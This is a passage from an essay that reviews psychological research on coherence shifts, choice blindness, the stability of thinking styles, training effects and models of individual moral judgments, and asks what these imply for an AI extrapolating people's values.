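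Holyoak and Derek Powell extended this account to everyday moral reasoning in a 2016 review, *Deontological Coherence*. They propose that people try to fit duties, rights and expected consequences together, and that no one kind of consideration automatically overrides the others. A moral verdict can then change what someone believes about the facts. For example, a woman who is coming to reject torture may also start to doubt that it would save lives.

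Holyoak and Simon describe an earlier study of opinions during the Gulf War of 1990–91, in which people who came to see Saddam Hussein more negatively also tended to become less supportive of pacifism. This fits the account, but the study was observational, so the same news could have changed both opinions.

### How long the shifts last

The legal studies mostly measured how convincing people found each argument. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked about weights directly in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*. They had 28 students choose between two imaginary jobs. One offered better pay and more holiday, while the other offered a shorter commute and a private office. The students rated the weight they gave each feature from 0 to 8.

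| Average weight on features that favoured | Before choosing | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| the chosen job | 5.70 | 5.90 | 5.16 |
| the rejected job | 5.70 | 4.57 | 4.75 |

The gap in weights grew from 0 to 1.33, mainly because students gave less weight to the rejected job's advantages, and then shrank to 0.41 over the week. Simon and colleagues conclude that the changes are temporary. This conclusion fits the students' ratings of how desirable each feature was, which returned to about their original level. The evidence is weaker for the weights, because the weight on the rejected job's advantages had barely recovered.

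In a second experiment, with 82 students and two pairs of jobs, desirability ratings in three of four groups returned to about their starting levels within 15 minutes. The exception was the largest group, the 63% who chose the better-paid job in one of the pairs. In *The Elasticity of Preferences*, people repeated the same choice six to eight weeks later. By then their ratings had returned almost to the original levels, and they moved again to support whichever option people chose the second time.

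PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* (2012) describes research in which people's preferences for holiday destinations still reflected their earlier choices about three years later. But people rated whole destinations, and someone can grow fonder of Greece because she chose it without changing how much she cares about beaches. The finding is therefore compatible with weights that return to normal.

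One could still defend the split assumption against these results by saying that a person's real weights are the resting values, and that the shifts are only temporary activity while the person decides. Simon and colleagues similarly distinguish a network's activations, which fade, from the strengths of its links, which last longer. But they expect shifts to last longer when a matter is unfamiliar or when people keep reopening a decision. They tested neither case, and decades of moral reflection would involve a good deal of both.

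### Defending a view one did not choose

If conclusions influence considerations, giving people a conclusion they didn't reach should change the reasons they offer. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did this with a magic trick. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some rated general principles, and others rated topical issues, such as whether governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight terrorism.

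A slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page. When participants folded that page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Their ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had marked 9 for forbidding surveillance now appeared to have marked 9 for permitting it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, including two of the reversed ones.

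In this experiment, 69% of participants failed to notice at least one reversal and accepted it as their own view, an effect called *choice blindness*. Three independent raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% of participants argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked. Participants missed 31% of the reversals even when they had marked an extreme answer (1 or 9). People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. But among politically active people, those given topical issues noticed reversals more often than those given general principles.

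Hall and colleagues' results show that people can easily find reasons for either side of a moral question. They are weaker evidence about weights, because nobody measured how much each reason counted for participants before or after the trick. Someone who finds her own mark of agreement beside a statement about a hard question also has some evidence that she agrees with it. The experimenters explained the trick at the end, so we can't tell whether the new opinions would have lasted. But opinions can change at least briefly. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in such experiments sometimes come to like the swapped option more within seconds.

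### Would ideal reflection remove these shifts?

Kim would probably be embarrassed to learn that six flights of stairs had changed how much she thought a promise mattered. If coherence shifts are mistakes, an AI should use her resting weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and keep her conclusion from influencing them. The split assumption would then describe the idealized Kim, though not the real one.

This is convincing for the stairs. But careful reasoners also work backwards from conclusions, as when they revise a principle to reach reflective equilibrium. An idealization therefore has to block some backward influence and keep the rest, and it isn't always obvious which to block. A pacifist who loses faith in pacifism after learning about one cruel dictator may have let her anger spread to an unrelated belief, or she may have learned how bad the consequences of pacifism would be. People will disagree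 about which happened, and how a person tells the two apart is part of their reasoning style.

More thinking may not remove the shifts either. They appeared when students were only trying to memorize the case. Scharf, Forst and colleagues note in *Cognitive and Cue-Related Determinants for the Existence and Strength of Coherence Shifts* that one model of decision-making predicts larger shifts when people deliberate more, though it is still unclear what determines their size.

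The shifts also distort memory, which is a problem for the proposal to idealize people in small steps that they approve one at a time. About half an hour after their first ratings, Holyoak and Simon's students tried to recall them. Those who had decided for Quest remembered an average of 0.16 when the true figure was −0.10, and those who had decided for Smith remembered −0.81 when it was −0.34. Someone who remembers her old views as closer to her current ones will think each step changed her less than it did. An AI could show her the original record if it had measured her views before she started reflecting.

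Removing the shifts would also make people less sure of their conclusions. The students in the first libel experiment split almost evenly, yet 75% of them chose one of the top two confidence ratings on a five-point scale. An AI that looked for strong agreement between people's extrapolated volitions could mistake many near-ties for firm convictions if it relied on their stated confidence.

### One updating rule for everyone

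A defender of the split assumption can also accept the shifts and put them in the shared reasoning. In Kim's network without the stairs, if the starting weights add up to 1,

settled weight on the promise = 2 × starting weight − 0.5

as long as the result is between 0 and 1. Kim goes from 0.6 to 0.7, and someone who starts at 0.45 goes to 0.4. They move in opposite directions, but the same rule applies to both. This is the updating model with the same U for everybody. It gives up the claim that reasoning leaves weights alone, but an AI would still need only a person's starting weights.

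The experiments are mostly consistent with this. In the first libel experiment, the two camps moved by similar amounts, 1.05 points towards Quest and 1.36 towards Smith. *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports similar shifts among people with different attitudes, and when people changed sides, their view of the facts changed to match. Of the ten questions that Holyoak and Simon asked beforehand, only the one about whether the law should regulate communication on the Internet predicted the verdict. Future Quest supporters averaged 1.96 on it and future Smith supporters −1.09. A shared rule could have turned that one difference into disagreement about the whole case.

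But a rule that magnifies small differences makes individuals hard to predict. Someone who starts at 0.51 on the promise keeps her word, while someone at 0.49 drives to the hospital. In a smaller version of the libel study, with 19 students, the two camps' first ratings were almost identical, at −0.34 and −0.30. Holyoak and Simon's program also includes some randomness, so the same network can reach the opposite verdict on another run. If people's reasoning is random in the same way, an AI that knew Kim's starting weights exactly could still predict only the odds of each verdict.

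The rule is also the same for everyone only if everyone has the same links. Suppose Leo has Kim's starting weights, but his two conclusions oppose each other with a strength of 0.7 instead of 0.6. Without the stairs, his weights settle at about 0.77 and 0.22. One extra style setting would account for this difference. But a network of 14 nodes has 91 possible links, and Holyoak and Simon chose the links in theirs for a single imaginary reasoner. Their experiments compare group averages, which can't show whether each person has their own pattern of links. To find out, an experimenter would have to estimate Kim's links from some of her decisions and use them to predict how her ratings change in other decisions.

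## Studies of training and of change over years

Even if an experimenter worked out Kim's links, an AI could use them to simulate decades of reflection only if the links stayed the same or changed in ways it could predict. The fixed-style model assumes they stay the same. Psychologists have tested something close to this assumption by giving people the same thinking-style test years apart. Other researchers have measured how people's thinking or decisions changed after they studied philosophy, economics or ethics.

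### How stable thinking style is

The best data come from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Psychologists traced 3,302 people who had taken the three-puzzle test in at least two of eleven online experiments between 2012 and 2017. On their first and last tests, 64% got the same score, and 93% had scores within one point of each other. The correlation between the two scores was high, though lower for people with longer gaps between tests.

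| People included | Number | Average gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,302 | 1.1 years | 0.81 |
| Longest half of gaps | 1,644 | 2.0 years | 0.76 |
| Longest quarter | 828 | 2.9 years | 0.76 |
| Longest tenth | 341 | 3.3 years | 0.74 |
| Longest twentieth | 170 | 3.8 years | 0.69 |

These correlations may overstate how stable the underlying habit is. The puzzles were the same each time, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers, right or wrong. But practice does not seem to help much. In the same data, each earlier attempt added about 0.14 points to a person's score. *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test* (Meyer, Zhou and Frederick, 2018) found a gain of only 0.024 points per attempt among 14,053 people, some of whom took the test 25 times. The gain came entirely from the minority who kept spending time on the puzzles.

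Need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys thinking, changes more during adolescence. *Becoming a “Hungry Mind”* (Lavrijsen, Aerts and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,409 Flemish students and found a correlation of 0.50 between their scores in grades 7 and 11, after allowing for measurement error. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the students in the top half in grade 7 were still there four years later, compared with the half expected by chance. In the same students, personality traits such as conscientiousness were about as stable.

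Average scores change less among adults. *A longitudinal study on the stability of the need for cognition* (2018) reports on 5,746 people who answered a questionnaire up to five times between 2008 and 2014. Average scores rose by 0.24 points among people under 25, and fell by 0.06 among those aged 25 to 49 and by 0.10 among older people. These averages can hide larger individual changes that cancel out. *A Theoretical Framework for the Development of Need for Cognition* found only four studies that followed the trait over time, including this one.

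There is less evidence about open-mindedness. *Age Differences in Open-Mindedness* (2022) compares 9,010 people aged 18 to 87, but comparing people of different ages can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations. Its two questionnaires on open-minded thinking also correlated only 0.27 with each other, so a person could score high on one and low on the other. *Actively open‐minded thinking in American adolescents* (Emlen Metz, Baelen and Yu, 2020) followed 1,551 students for 18 months and found that a large majority valued open-minded thinking and were capable of it. People may therefore differ more in when they use this ability than in whether they have it.

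*Cross-Temporal Exploration of the Relationship Between Wisdom-Related Cognitive Broadening and Subjective Well-Being* has the longest follow-up, with three surveys of a national US sample over 20 years. It relates changes in people's open-minded reflection and humility to changes in their well-being, so it treats these habits as changeable during adulthood.

An AI could reasonably treat an adult's cognitive reflection score as fixed for a few years. It would have less reason to treat a teenager's love of thinking, or anyone's openness to argument, as fixed for that long.

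### Philosophy students

Philosophy graduates do well on reasoning tests, but good reasoners may be more likely to choose philosophy. Prinzing and Vazquez (2024), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, found no strong evidence either way about whether studying philosophy improves reasoning. Students in the first week of an introductory course already scored far above the general population on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test.

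Prinzing and Vazquez (2025), in *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, then used surveys of 649,511 students at 804 US colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. Students had reported their test scores and habits at the start of their first year and the end of their last. The surveys confirmed the self-selection. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance exam, had 57% greater odds of majoring in philosophy. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a "Habits of Mind" questionnaire, which asks about traits such as curiosity and intellectual rigour, had 34% greater odds.

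Prinzing and Vazquez in effect compared philosophy majors with other students who had started college with the same scores. Anything that had affected those scores before college, such as a good school or educated parents, should therefore have little effect on the comparison.

| Final-year measure | Philosophy majors' lead, in standard deviations | Rank among majors |
|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal (graduate school entrance exam) | 0.48 | 1st of 57 |
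| LSAT (law school entrance exam) | 0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| Habits of Mind (self-report) | 0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation (self-reported openness to other views) | 0.21 | 6th of 62 |

Philosophy majors had no significant lead on the quantitative part of the GRE, as one would expect if philosophy teaches verbal and logical skills. Prinzing and Vazquez also looked for signs that only the best philosophy students take these exams, and found none. A second method, which weights students by how likely they were to choose philosophy, gave similar results.

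Self-selection could still explain part of these results. The SAT has no section on logic, so adjusting for it may not remove a head start in logic on the LSAT. Questionnaires are also imprecise, and adjusting for an imprecise score removes only part of an earlier difference. If future philosophy majors began 0.3 standard deviations ahead on Habits of Mind and the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.8, imprecision alone could produce an apparent effect of up to 0.06, which would still leave most of the 0.24. But philosophy students may also learn to describe themselves as people who question things, which could raise their scores without any change in their habits.

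The two exams measure skill, while the questionnaires come closer to measuring style. The effects on the questionnaires are small. A lead of 0.24 means that about 59% of philosophy majors would score above the other students' average. The surveys also don't connect these changes to moral views, so they can't show whether becoming more open-minded led anyone to different moral conclusions.

### Judges and law students

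The evidence on conclusions is better for economics training. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran a two-week course where economists such as Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson taught judges subjects like property rights, regulation and basic statistics. By 1990, about 40% of US federal judges had attended.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured how each judge's decisions changed after the course, relative to colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. They left out judges who never attended, because those judges' decisions were already following a different trend. Judges had limited control over which year they attended, because the course was often oversubscribed and admitted them in the order they applied. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so a change in a judge's decisions is unlikely to reflect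 a change in the cases.

In the years just after the course, the vocabulary of appeals judges' written opinions moved about 0.3 standard deviations closer to that of law and economics, and these judges voted against labour and environmental regulators about 16 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, although the course had not emphasized criminal law.

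Of these outcomes, vocabulary is the closest to a measure of reasoning, since votes and sentences are conclusions. Judges' use of statistical language did not increase, so they seem to have picked up economic concepts rather than an interest in data. They may also have picked up some of their teachers' opinions. The rise in prison sentences was 8 points for other crimes but only 4 for drug crimes, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and Friedman was a well-known advocate of legalizing drugs. A judge who had only started to reason more about deterrence would probably have become harsher on both kinds of crime. However, the difference between the two rises could also be due to chance.

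The result on regulators is the least secure. In most versions of the analysis, judges were already moving against the regulators in the three years before they attended, and Ash and colleagues accept that a change in outlook might have led some of them to sign up. The course may also have worked through the mailings, later workshops and conservative legal contacts that followed it. Because the judges used for comparison also attended, the design can measure only short-run effects. The change in vocabulary faded over time, but this doesn't show that the judges returned to their old way of thinking, since the rest of the profession was learning economics too.

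Yale Law School randomly assigns new students to teachers for their compulsory first-term courses, which removes the problem of self-selection. Some of those teachers have a background in economics and others in philosophy or history. In *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences*, Fisman, Kariv and Markovits (2009) had 66 of the students make 50 decisions each about dividing money with an anonymous fellow student. In some decisions, giving up one token gave the other person more than one, and in others it gave them less.

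This distinguishes selfishness from two ways of being fair. Someone who cares about efficiency, meaning the total for both people, gives more when giving is cheap. Someone who cares about equality spends more on the other person when giving is expensive, to keep that person from falling behind.

Students whose teachers included an economist but no humanist spent 21 percentage points less of their budget on the other person than students who had a humanist but no economist. This estimate comes from a model that allows for the many people who gave nothing. The economists' students also cared more about efficiency. When the price of giving rose from 0.68 to 1.47 tokens, they cut their spending on the other person by about 11 percentage points more than the humanists' students did.

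The students had come to give different weights to their own gain, the total payment and equality, but they hadn't necessarily become better or worse at judging arguments. To check whether the economists' students were merely better at spotting the efficient choice, Fisman and colleagues ran a second set of decisions in which they labelled the choice with the largest total and the one with equal payments. The difference between the groups remained.

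With only 66 students and 15 teachers, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and something else about the teachers might explain it. Fisman and colleagues also had too few students to tell whether the effect faded by the third year. But if the effect is real, an AI's record of these students' weights from the day they arrived would have been out of date within a few terms, by an amount that depended on which teachers they were randomly assigned.

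### Ethics classes and meat

A single lesson can change both what people think and what they do. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. The researchers divided the students into two groups. One group read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, and the other read one about giving to charity. Each student then attended a 50-minute discussion and could watch a video on the same topic. Cokelet and Singer expected the students who studied meat to buy less of it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

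About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reports no sign of a rebound in the two months of receipts.

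In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) ran a similar experiment with 730 students and showed the video to half of those who studied meat ethics. According to Faunalytics' summary for animal advocates, which has the same title, the class again made students more critical of factory farming, and they bought less meat afterwards.

Both experiments measured conclusions and behaviour, not reasoning style. A student could change her mind about meat without changing how she reasons. It is also unclear how much the argument contributed to any such change. In the first experiment, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Enrolment in the discussion groups was close to random in only one of the two terms.

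Students don't always adopt their teachers' views. Baum, Endara and Paulson (2026) estimated professors' influence on students' politics at a large US university, using the more or less random timing of when professors teach a given course. Taking 3.2 more courses with Democratic professors lowered a student's chance of being a Democrat by 0.4 percentage points, which is effectively no change. Party membership is a crude measure, though, because a student could become much more concerned about equality without changing parties. Baum and colleagues also found that students choose teachers whose politics resemble their own, so in ordinary life people's existing outlook helps determine what they are taught.

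### Drifting, settling and endorsed change

Nobody has observed a person reflecting for fifty years with full information, so any conclusion about such reflection is extrapolated from much shorter periods. Fifty years is long enough for 1,300 courses the length of the judges', and the effects of later courses might shrink, cancel or reinforce each other, so we can't simply scale up the 16-percentage-point effect of one course. The studies show that people's weights and habits of thought can start to change quickly, but they provide little evidence about where such changes end.

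A reasoning style *drifts* if it changes like Moorhouse and MacAskill's random walk, without tending towards any particular point. Suppose Ben's 90% threshold changes by a random amount each year, typically 2 percentage points. After four years it will typically be 4 points from where it began, and after fifty years about 14. A style *settles* if something keeps pulling it back to a resting level. If Ben's threshold also moves a fifth of the way back to 90% each year, it will typically be 3 points from 90% after four years and still only about 3.3 after fifty.

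After four years, a correlation that keeps falling is hard to distinguish from one that levels off, and the data on cognitive reflection have the same problem. The correlation between scores on two tests fell from 0.81 when the tests were an average of 1.1 years apart to 0.69 at 3.8 years. If it kept falling by the same percentage each year, it would be about 0.05 after fifty years, and today's scores would be almost useless to an AI by then. But only 170 people had the longest gaps, and the 95% confidence interval for their correlation runs from 0.60 to 0.76. The decline may already have stopped, in which case today's scores would remain useful for decades.

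Settling is much easier for an AI to handle than drift, because the AI could skip the intermediate years and use the resting level. If everyone has the same resting level, long reflection would remove differences in style, as the split assumption requires. If each person has their own, the fixed-style model would work, provided the AI measured the resting level rather than a temporary departure from it. If style drifts, the AI could give only a range of possible versions of Ben, unless it could predict the events that caused each change.

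Neither pattern settles whether a change should count towards what Ben would want. A change is *endorsed* if it follows a rule that the person accepts. Suppose Ben reviews his old decisions every year. He lowers his threshold by 1 point for each rejected argument he now thinks was sound, and raises it by 3 points for each accepted argument he now thinks was not. He has endorsed the change even if his threshold ends up far from 90%. To follow him, the AI would need to know his rule and predict which arguments he would later think were sound.

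The training studies offer only weak evidence about whether people endorsed the ways they changed. The judges chose to attend, and many praised the course afterwards. One, Paul Michel, wrote that it helped to provide "a principled basis for deciding close cases". But a judge can value economics without wanting to become more likely to send people to prison. The Yale students didn't choose their teachers, and may never have known that those teachers affected how they shared money. None of these researchers asked people beforehand which changes in themselves they would accept. Such an experiment would be feasible and would bear more directly on extrapolated volition than another measurement of how much people change.

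Someone reflecting for decades would also choose what to study next. If curious students choose philosophy and philosophy makes them more curious, small differences between people could grow. Designers could prevent this by giving everyone the same curriculum, but the Yale results suggest that the choice of curriculum would then affect everyone's conclusions. A balanced curriculum might help if opposing influences cancel out. In Fisman and colleagues' data, the middle group's giving fell between that of the economists' students and that of the humanists' students, but only 11 of its 26 students had been taught by one teacher of each kind. The other 15 had been taught by neither.

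## Predicting a person's moral judgments from a few numbers

The most direct test of the split assumption is to predict how Ben will answer new moral questions now, since nobody can check a forecast of what he will think after fifty years of reflection. If shared reasoning and a few personal weights are enough, a small model fitted to some of Ben's answers should predict his other answers about as well as asking him the same questions again would. If the model does much worse, something else about Ben matters, possibly his reasoning style.

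### From weights to a choice

In the standard model, an option's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. A logistic function turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(choosing A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

where d is A's score minus B's.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In one case, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited 3 years. (The patients also differed in body weight and expected working hours, which this example ignores.)

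Suppose Mia's weights are 0.2 for each year of life gained, 2 for each dependent and 0.5 for each year of waiting. Patient A scores 2 + 2 + 2.5 = 6.5 and patient B scores 4 + 0 + 1.5 = 5.5. The difference is 1, so the model gives Mia a 73% chance of choosing A. Nils has the same weights except that his weight for each year of life gained is 0.4. With his weights, A scores 8.5 and B scores 9.5, so the model gives him a 27% chance of choosing A.

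The sum and the logistic function make up the shared reasoning, R, and only the weights are personal. But the overall size of a person's weights is something like a style setting, because it measures how consistently they follow their own priorities. If all of Mia's weights doubled, a dependent would still be worth ten years of life to her, but her chance of choosing A would rise from 73% to 88%.

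Most people answer too few questions for anyone to estimate their weights from their answers alone, so researchers usually assume that each person's weights come from a group distribution. Suppose the average weight on a year of life in Olga's group is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Her own answers give an estimate of 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. Averaging the two in proportion to their precision gives 0.26. The estimate moves towards 0.5 as she answers more questions.

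### The Moral Machine and its successors

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied this model to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Each session has 13 dilemmas involving 20 kinds of character, such as an old man or a female doctor. Kim and colleagues estimated how much weight each visitor gave to abstract features such as being elderly. They used the visitor's first eight answers to predict the other five.

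The predictions improved as the group grew, up to 128 people. A version that estimated each person's weights separately did not improve, because it did not use other people's answers. The full model also did better than versions with no personal weights. Visitors took longer over dilemmas where the model gave near 50–50 odds for their choice, which is some evidence that the scores reflect how hard the choice felt.

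Later researchers looked for patterns that a weighted sum misses. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) and *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) compared weighted-sum models of Moral Machine choices with neural networks, which can learn patterns that nobody specified, and used the networks to improve the simpler models. *ConjointNet* (2025) combines linear and non-linear parts in one model, using about 15 million dilemmas. A pattern that holds across all visitors belongs in the shared reasoning, however complicated it is, so these improvements are not evidence against the split assumption.

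Recent papers still use weighted sums. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) represents each of 137 countries by 24 weights estimated from its Moral Machine answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) represents each of 2,387 people by 15 weights on features drawn from a language model's numerical representation of the options. These features are more sophisticated than those used in 2018.

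Personal models don't always predict much better than a single model for everyone, and they can predict worse when there isn't enough data to fit them. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) fitted small neural networks to Moral Machine answers, with 30 training answers per person. Individual networks predicted 79% of choices on average and a single collective network predicted 77%, a difference that chance could easily produce. With another type of network, the individual models predicted only 67% while the collective one stayed at 77%, perhaps because 30 answers were too few to train an individual model.

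### Thresholds and shortcuts

A model can predict someone's choices without describing how they choose. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people in the US about kidney allocation and asked them to explain their choices between patients (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*).

Half of them did not weigh a feature in proportion to its size. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Four counted waiting time mainly once it reached five to ten years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live that long on average. Some ignored a difference they considered small, such as two years on the waiting list.

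People also combined features in different ways. In difficult cases, eight of the 20 decided by a single important feature, while four gave each patient points. For some, one feature changed the importance of another. Two said that having children to support should count only if the children, or the patient, were young.

A weighted sum is a fairly good description of the people who gave points, but it can't represent a threshold or a feature that matters only in some contexts. Using either one is part of reasoning style, because it concerns how people handle considerations rather than how much they care about each one. When Keswani and colleagues described five strategies to participants, most said assigning weights or following if-then rules was closest to what they did. Those who favoured weights could say which features mattered more, but not by how much.

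People's explanations may not be accurate. In the choice-blindness experiment, many people argued for opinions they had never expressed. To find out whether the thresholds are real, researchers have to check whether including them improves predictions, but first they need to know how predictable people are.

### How often people repeat their own answers

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose one patient from each of a series of pairs of kidney patients, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and features in a different order. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants chose their usual patient more than 99% of the time in the three easy repeated pairs and 86% to 88% of the time in the three controversial ones. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six.

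The case that divided Mia and Nils was one of the controversial ones. Overall, 53% of answers favoured patient A, but the average person gave their own usual answer 86% of the time. On this case, a model that predicted each person's usual answer would be right 86% of the time, compared with about 53% for one that always predicted the majority choice. Personal information is therefore very useful on questions that split the group, even though it may add little to a model's average accuracy over many easier ones.

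People do not seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness. When they departed from their usual answer in that case, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They were also less consistent when their estimated scores for the two patients were close, as the logistic function implies.

People's answers to other moral questions change similarly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, about a week apart. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. On average, 14% of judgments switched from one side of the scale to the other. The rate was lowest (8%) for a case about killing a patient to transplant his organs and reached 20% for the least stable dilemma.

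Few of these changes came from new reasons. When 241 participants judged the dilemmas a third time, changes from the first week often hadn't lasted. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any, and these people made less than a fifth of the changes. If most changes are just wavering, an AI could reasonably try to predict a person's usual answer and ignore the exceptions.

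People change fewer judgments over a shorter interval. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked people to judge everyday disputes from Reddit twice in the same session. Among those who learned nothing new in between, 5.3% of judgments switched or became less confident, compared with 15.9% among those who learned how many Reddit users disagreed with them. Some week-to-week variation that looks random may therefore come from other people's opinions, which a model based only on the dilemma and the person would miss.

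Rewording a question may change people's answers more than asking it again a week later. According to *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), people took the same position on only 33% of question pairs that posed the same trade-off in two ways. Some pairs turned a choice into a rating or changed what was at stake, so people may have seen a real difference between the two questions. But if answers depend this much on presentation, weights estimated from one questionnaire may not predict answers to another.

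### The accuracy ceiling

When a person answers the same case differently at different times, this limits how accurately any model can predict their answers. Suppose Mia chooses patient A 86% of the times she sees a certain case, and varies at random. A model that always predicts A will be right 86% of the time, and no model can do better without knowing what differs from one occasion to the next.

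Her own earlier answer is a worse guide. It matches her next answer if she chooses A both times or B both times, which has a probability of

0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76

A model can therefore predict Mia's answers better than her own repeat answers do. Matching her repeat answers is a reasonable first test, but a model that passes it may still fall up to 10 percentage points short of the 86% ceiling, which is the fairer target.

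Most studies report how often people switch, and the ceiling has to be worked out from that. If a share r of judgments switch between two occasions, and each person varies at random around a settled tendency, the ceiling lies between

1 − r and (1 + √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's 14% switching rate puts the highest possible prediction accuracy between 86% and 92%, leaving aside people who moved to or from the midpoint of the scale. The limit is 92% if every judgment is slightly unstable, and 86% if 28% of judgments are coin tosses and the rest never change. It is probably in between, because people who had switched on a dilemma once had almost five times the odds of switching on it again.

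People gave their usual answer 96% of the time in the first kidney study and 93% in the second, averaged over the easy and controversial cases. These figures are a rough ceiling on how accurately anyone could predict answers to the other cases, which Boerstler and colleagues generated at random and did not repeat. The true ceiling is lower if the random cases tend to be harder than the repeated ones.

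### How much style settings add

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* uses the same kidney data to test whether thresholds and shortcuts improve prediction. Its model first applies a separate rule to each feature. The rule can ignore the feature, count it in proportion to its value, or count it only above some level, and can also depend on one other feature. The model then adds up the results and turns them into a choice. The researchers fitted every model to 70% of a person's answers and tested it on the remaining 30%.

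They also invented five decision-makers who followed rules like those that Keswani and colleagues' participants had described, so their thresholds were certain to be real.

| Model | First kidney study (15 people) | Second kidney study (40 people) | Invented decision-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with logistic function | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

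For real people, the two-stage model was no more accurate than the weighted sum in the first study and one percentage point more accurate in the second. That gain disappeared in another version of the two-stage model. The weighted sum was within about 6 points of the rough ceiling in the first study and 4 in the second, so there was little room to improve. Part of that gap must come from errors in estimating each person's weights.

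The invented decision-makers show that the method can detect thresholds when they exist. Even for them, though, the gain was only 4 points, because a weighted sum can imitate a threshold quite well. Suppose Olga gives a patient 2 points for having any dependents, however many there are, and 0.2 points for each year of life gained. A weighted sum fitted to her choices might give 1 point per dependent. But if one patient has three dependents and the other has one but would gain 5 more years, Olga favours the second by 1 point, while the weighted sum favours the first by 1 point.

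Olga and the weighted sum disagree only within limited ranges. If one patient has one dependent and the other has none, Olga gives the first a lead of 2 points and the weighted sum gives a lead of 1, so they disagree only if the other patient would gain between 5 and 10 more years of life. If one patient has two dependents and the other has none, both give a lead of 2 points, so they always agree. Outside these ranges, the weighted sum predicts Olga's choice correctly but doesn't describe how she makes it.

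The two-stage model could still be worth using for some people. One participant in the first kidney study mostly considered whether a patient had any dependents, rather than how many, and cared about years of life gained only when the patient had none. The two-stage model captured both habits and predicted 78% of this person's choices, compared with 76% for the weighted sum. However, it needs more numbers per person. The first study had four features with three possible values each, so a weighted sum uses four numbers. Separate rules for each feature need eight, and letting one feature change the rules for the other three brings the total to 20. That is still a short list, so a defender of the fixed-style model could accept it.

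General measures of thinking style add little to predictions of who will change an answer from one week to the next. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data, actively open-minded thinking did not predict switching. People who scored one standard deviation higher on need for cognition had 18% higher odds of switching, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test had 16% lower odds. For someone with the average switching rate of 14%, these differences would change the rate to about 16% and 12%, respectively. The need-for-cognition questionnaire had a reliability of only 0.47, so a more reliable one might show a stronger link. These results don't show whether thinking style predicts which answers people give.

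### Changing rules or noisy answers

Boerstler and colleagues tested whether people change how they decide from one session to the next. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions with the same person agreed on 80% of pairs. When the sessions came from a simulated person who always followed the same rule, the models agreed on 89%. The researchers took the difference as evidence that real people do change how they decide between sessions.

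Random variation could also explain the disagreement between models from different sessions. The imaginary person never made an exception to the rule, while someone with Mia's fixed weights would sometimes choose B in a close case. Those exceptions would make the models disagree more often, even if her reasoning stayed the same. A fairer comparison would use an imaginary person who wavers in close cases as often as real people do.

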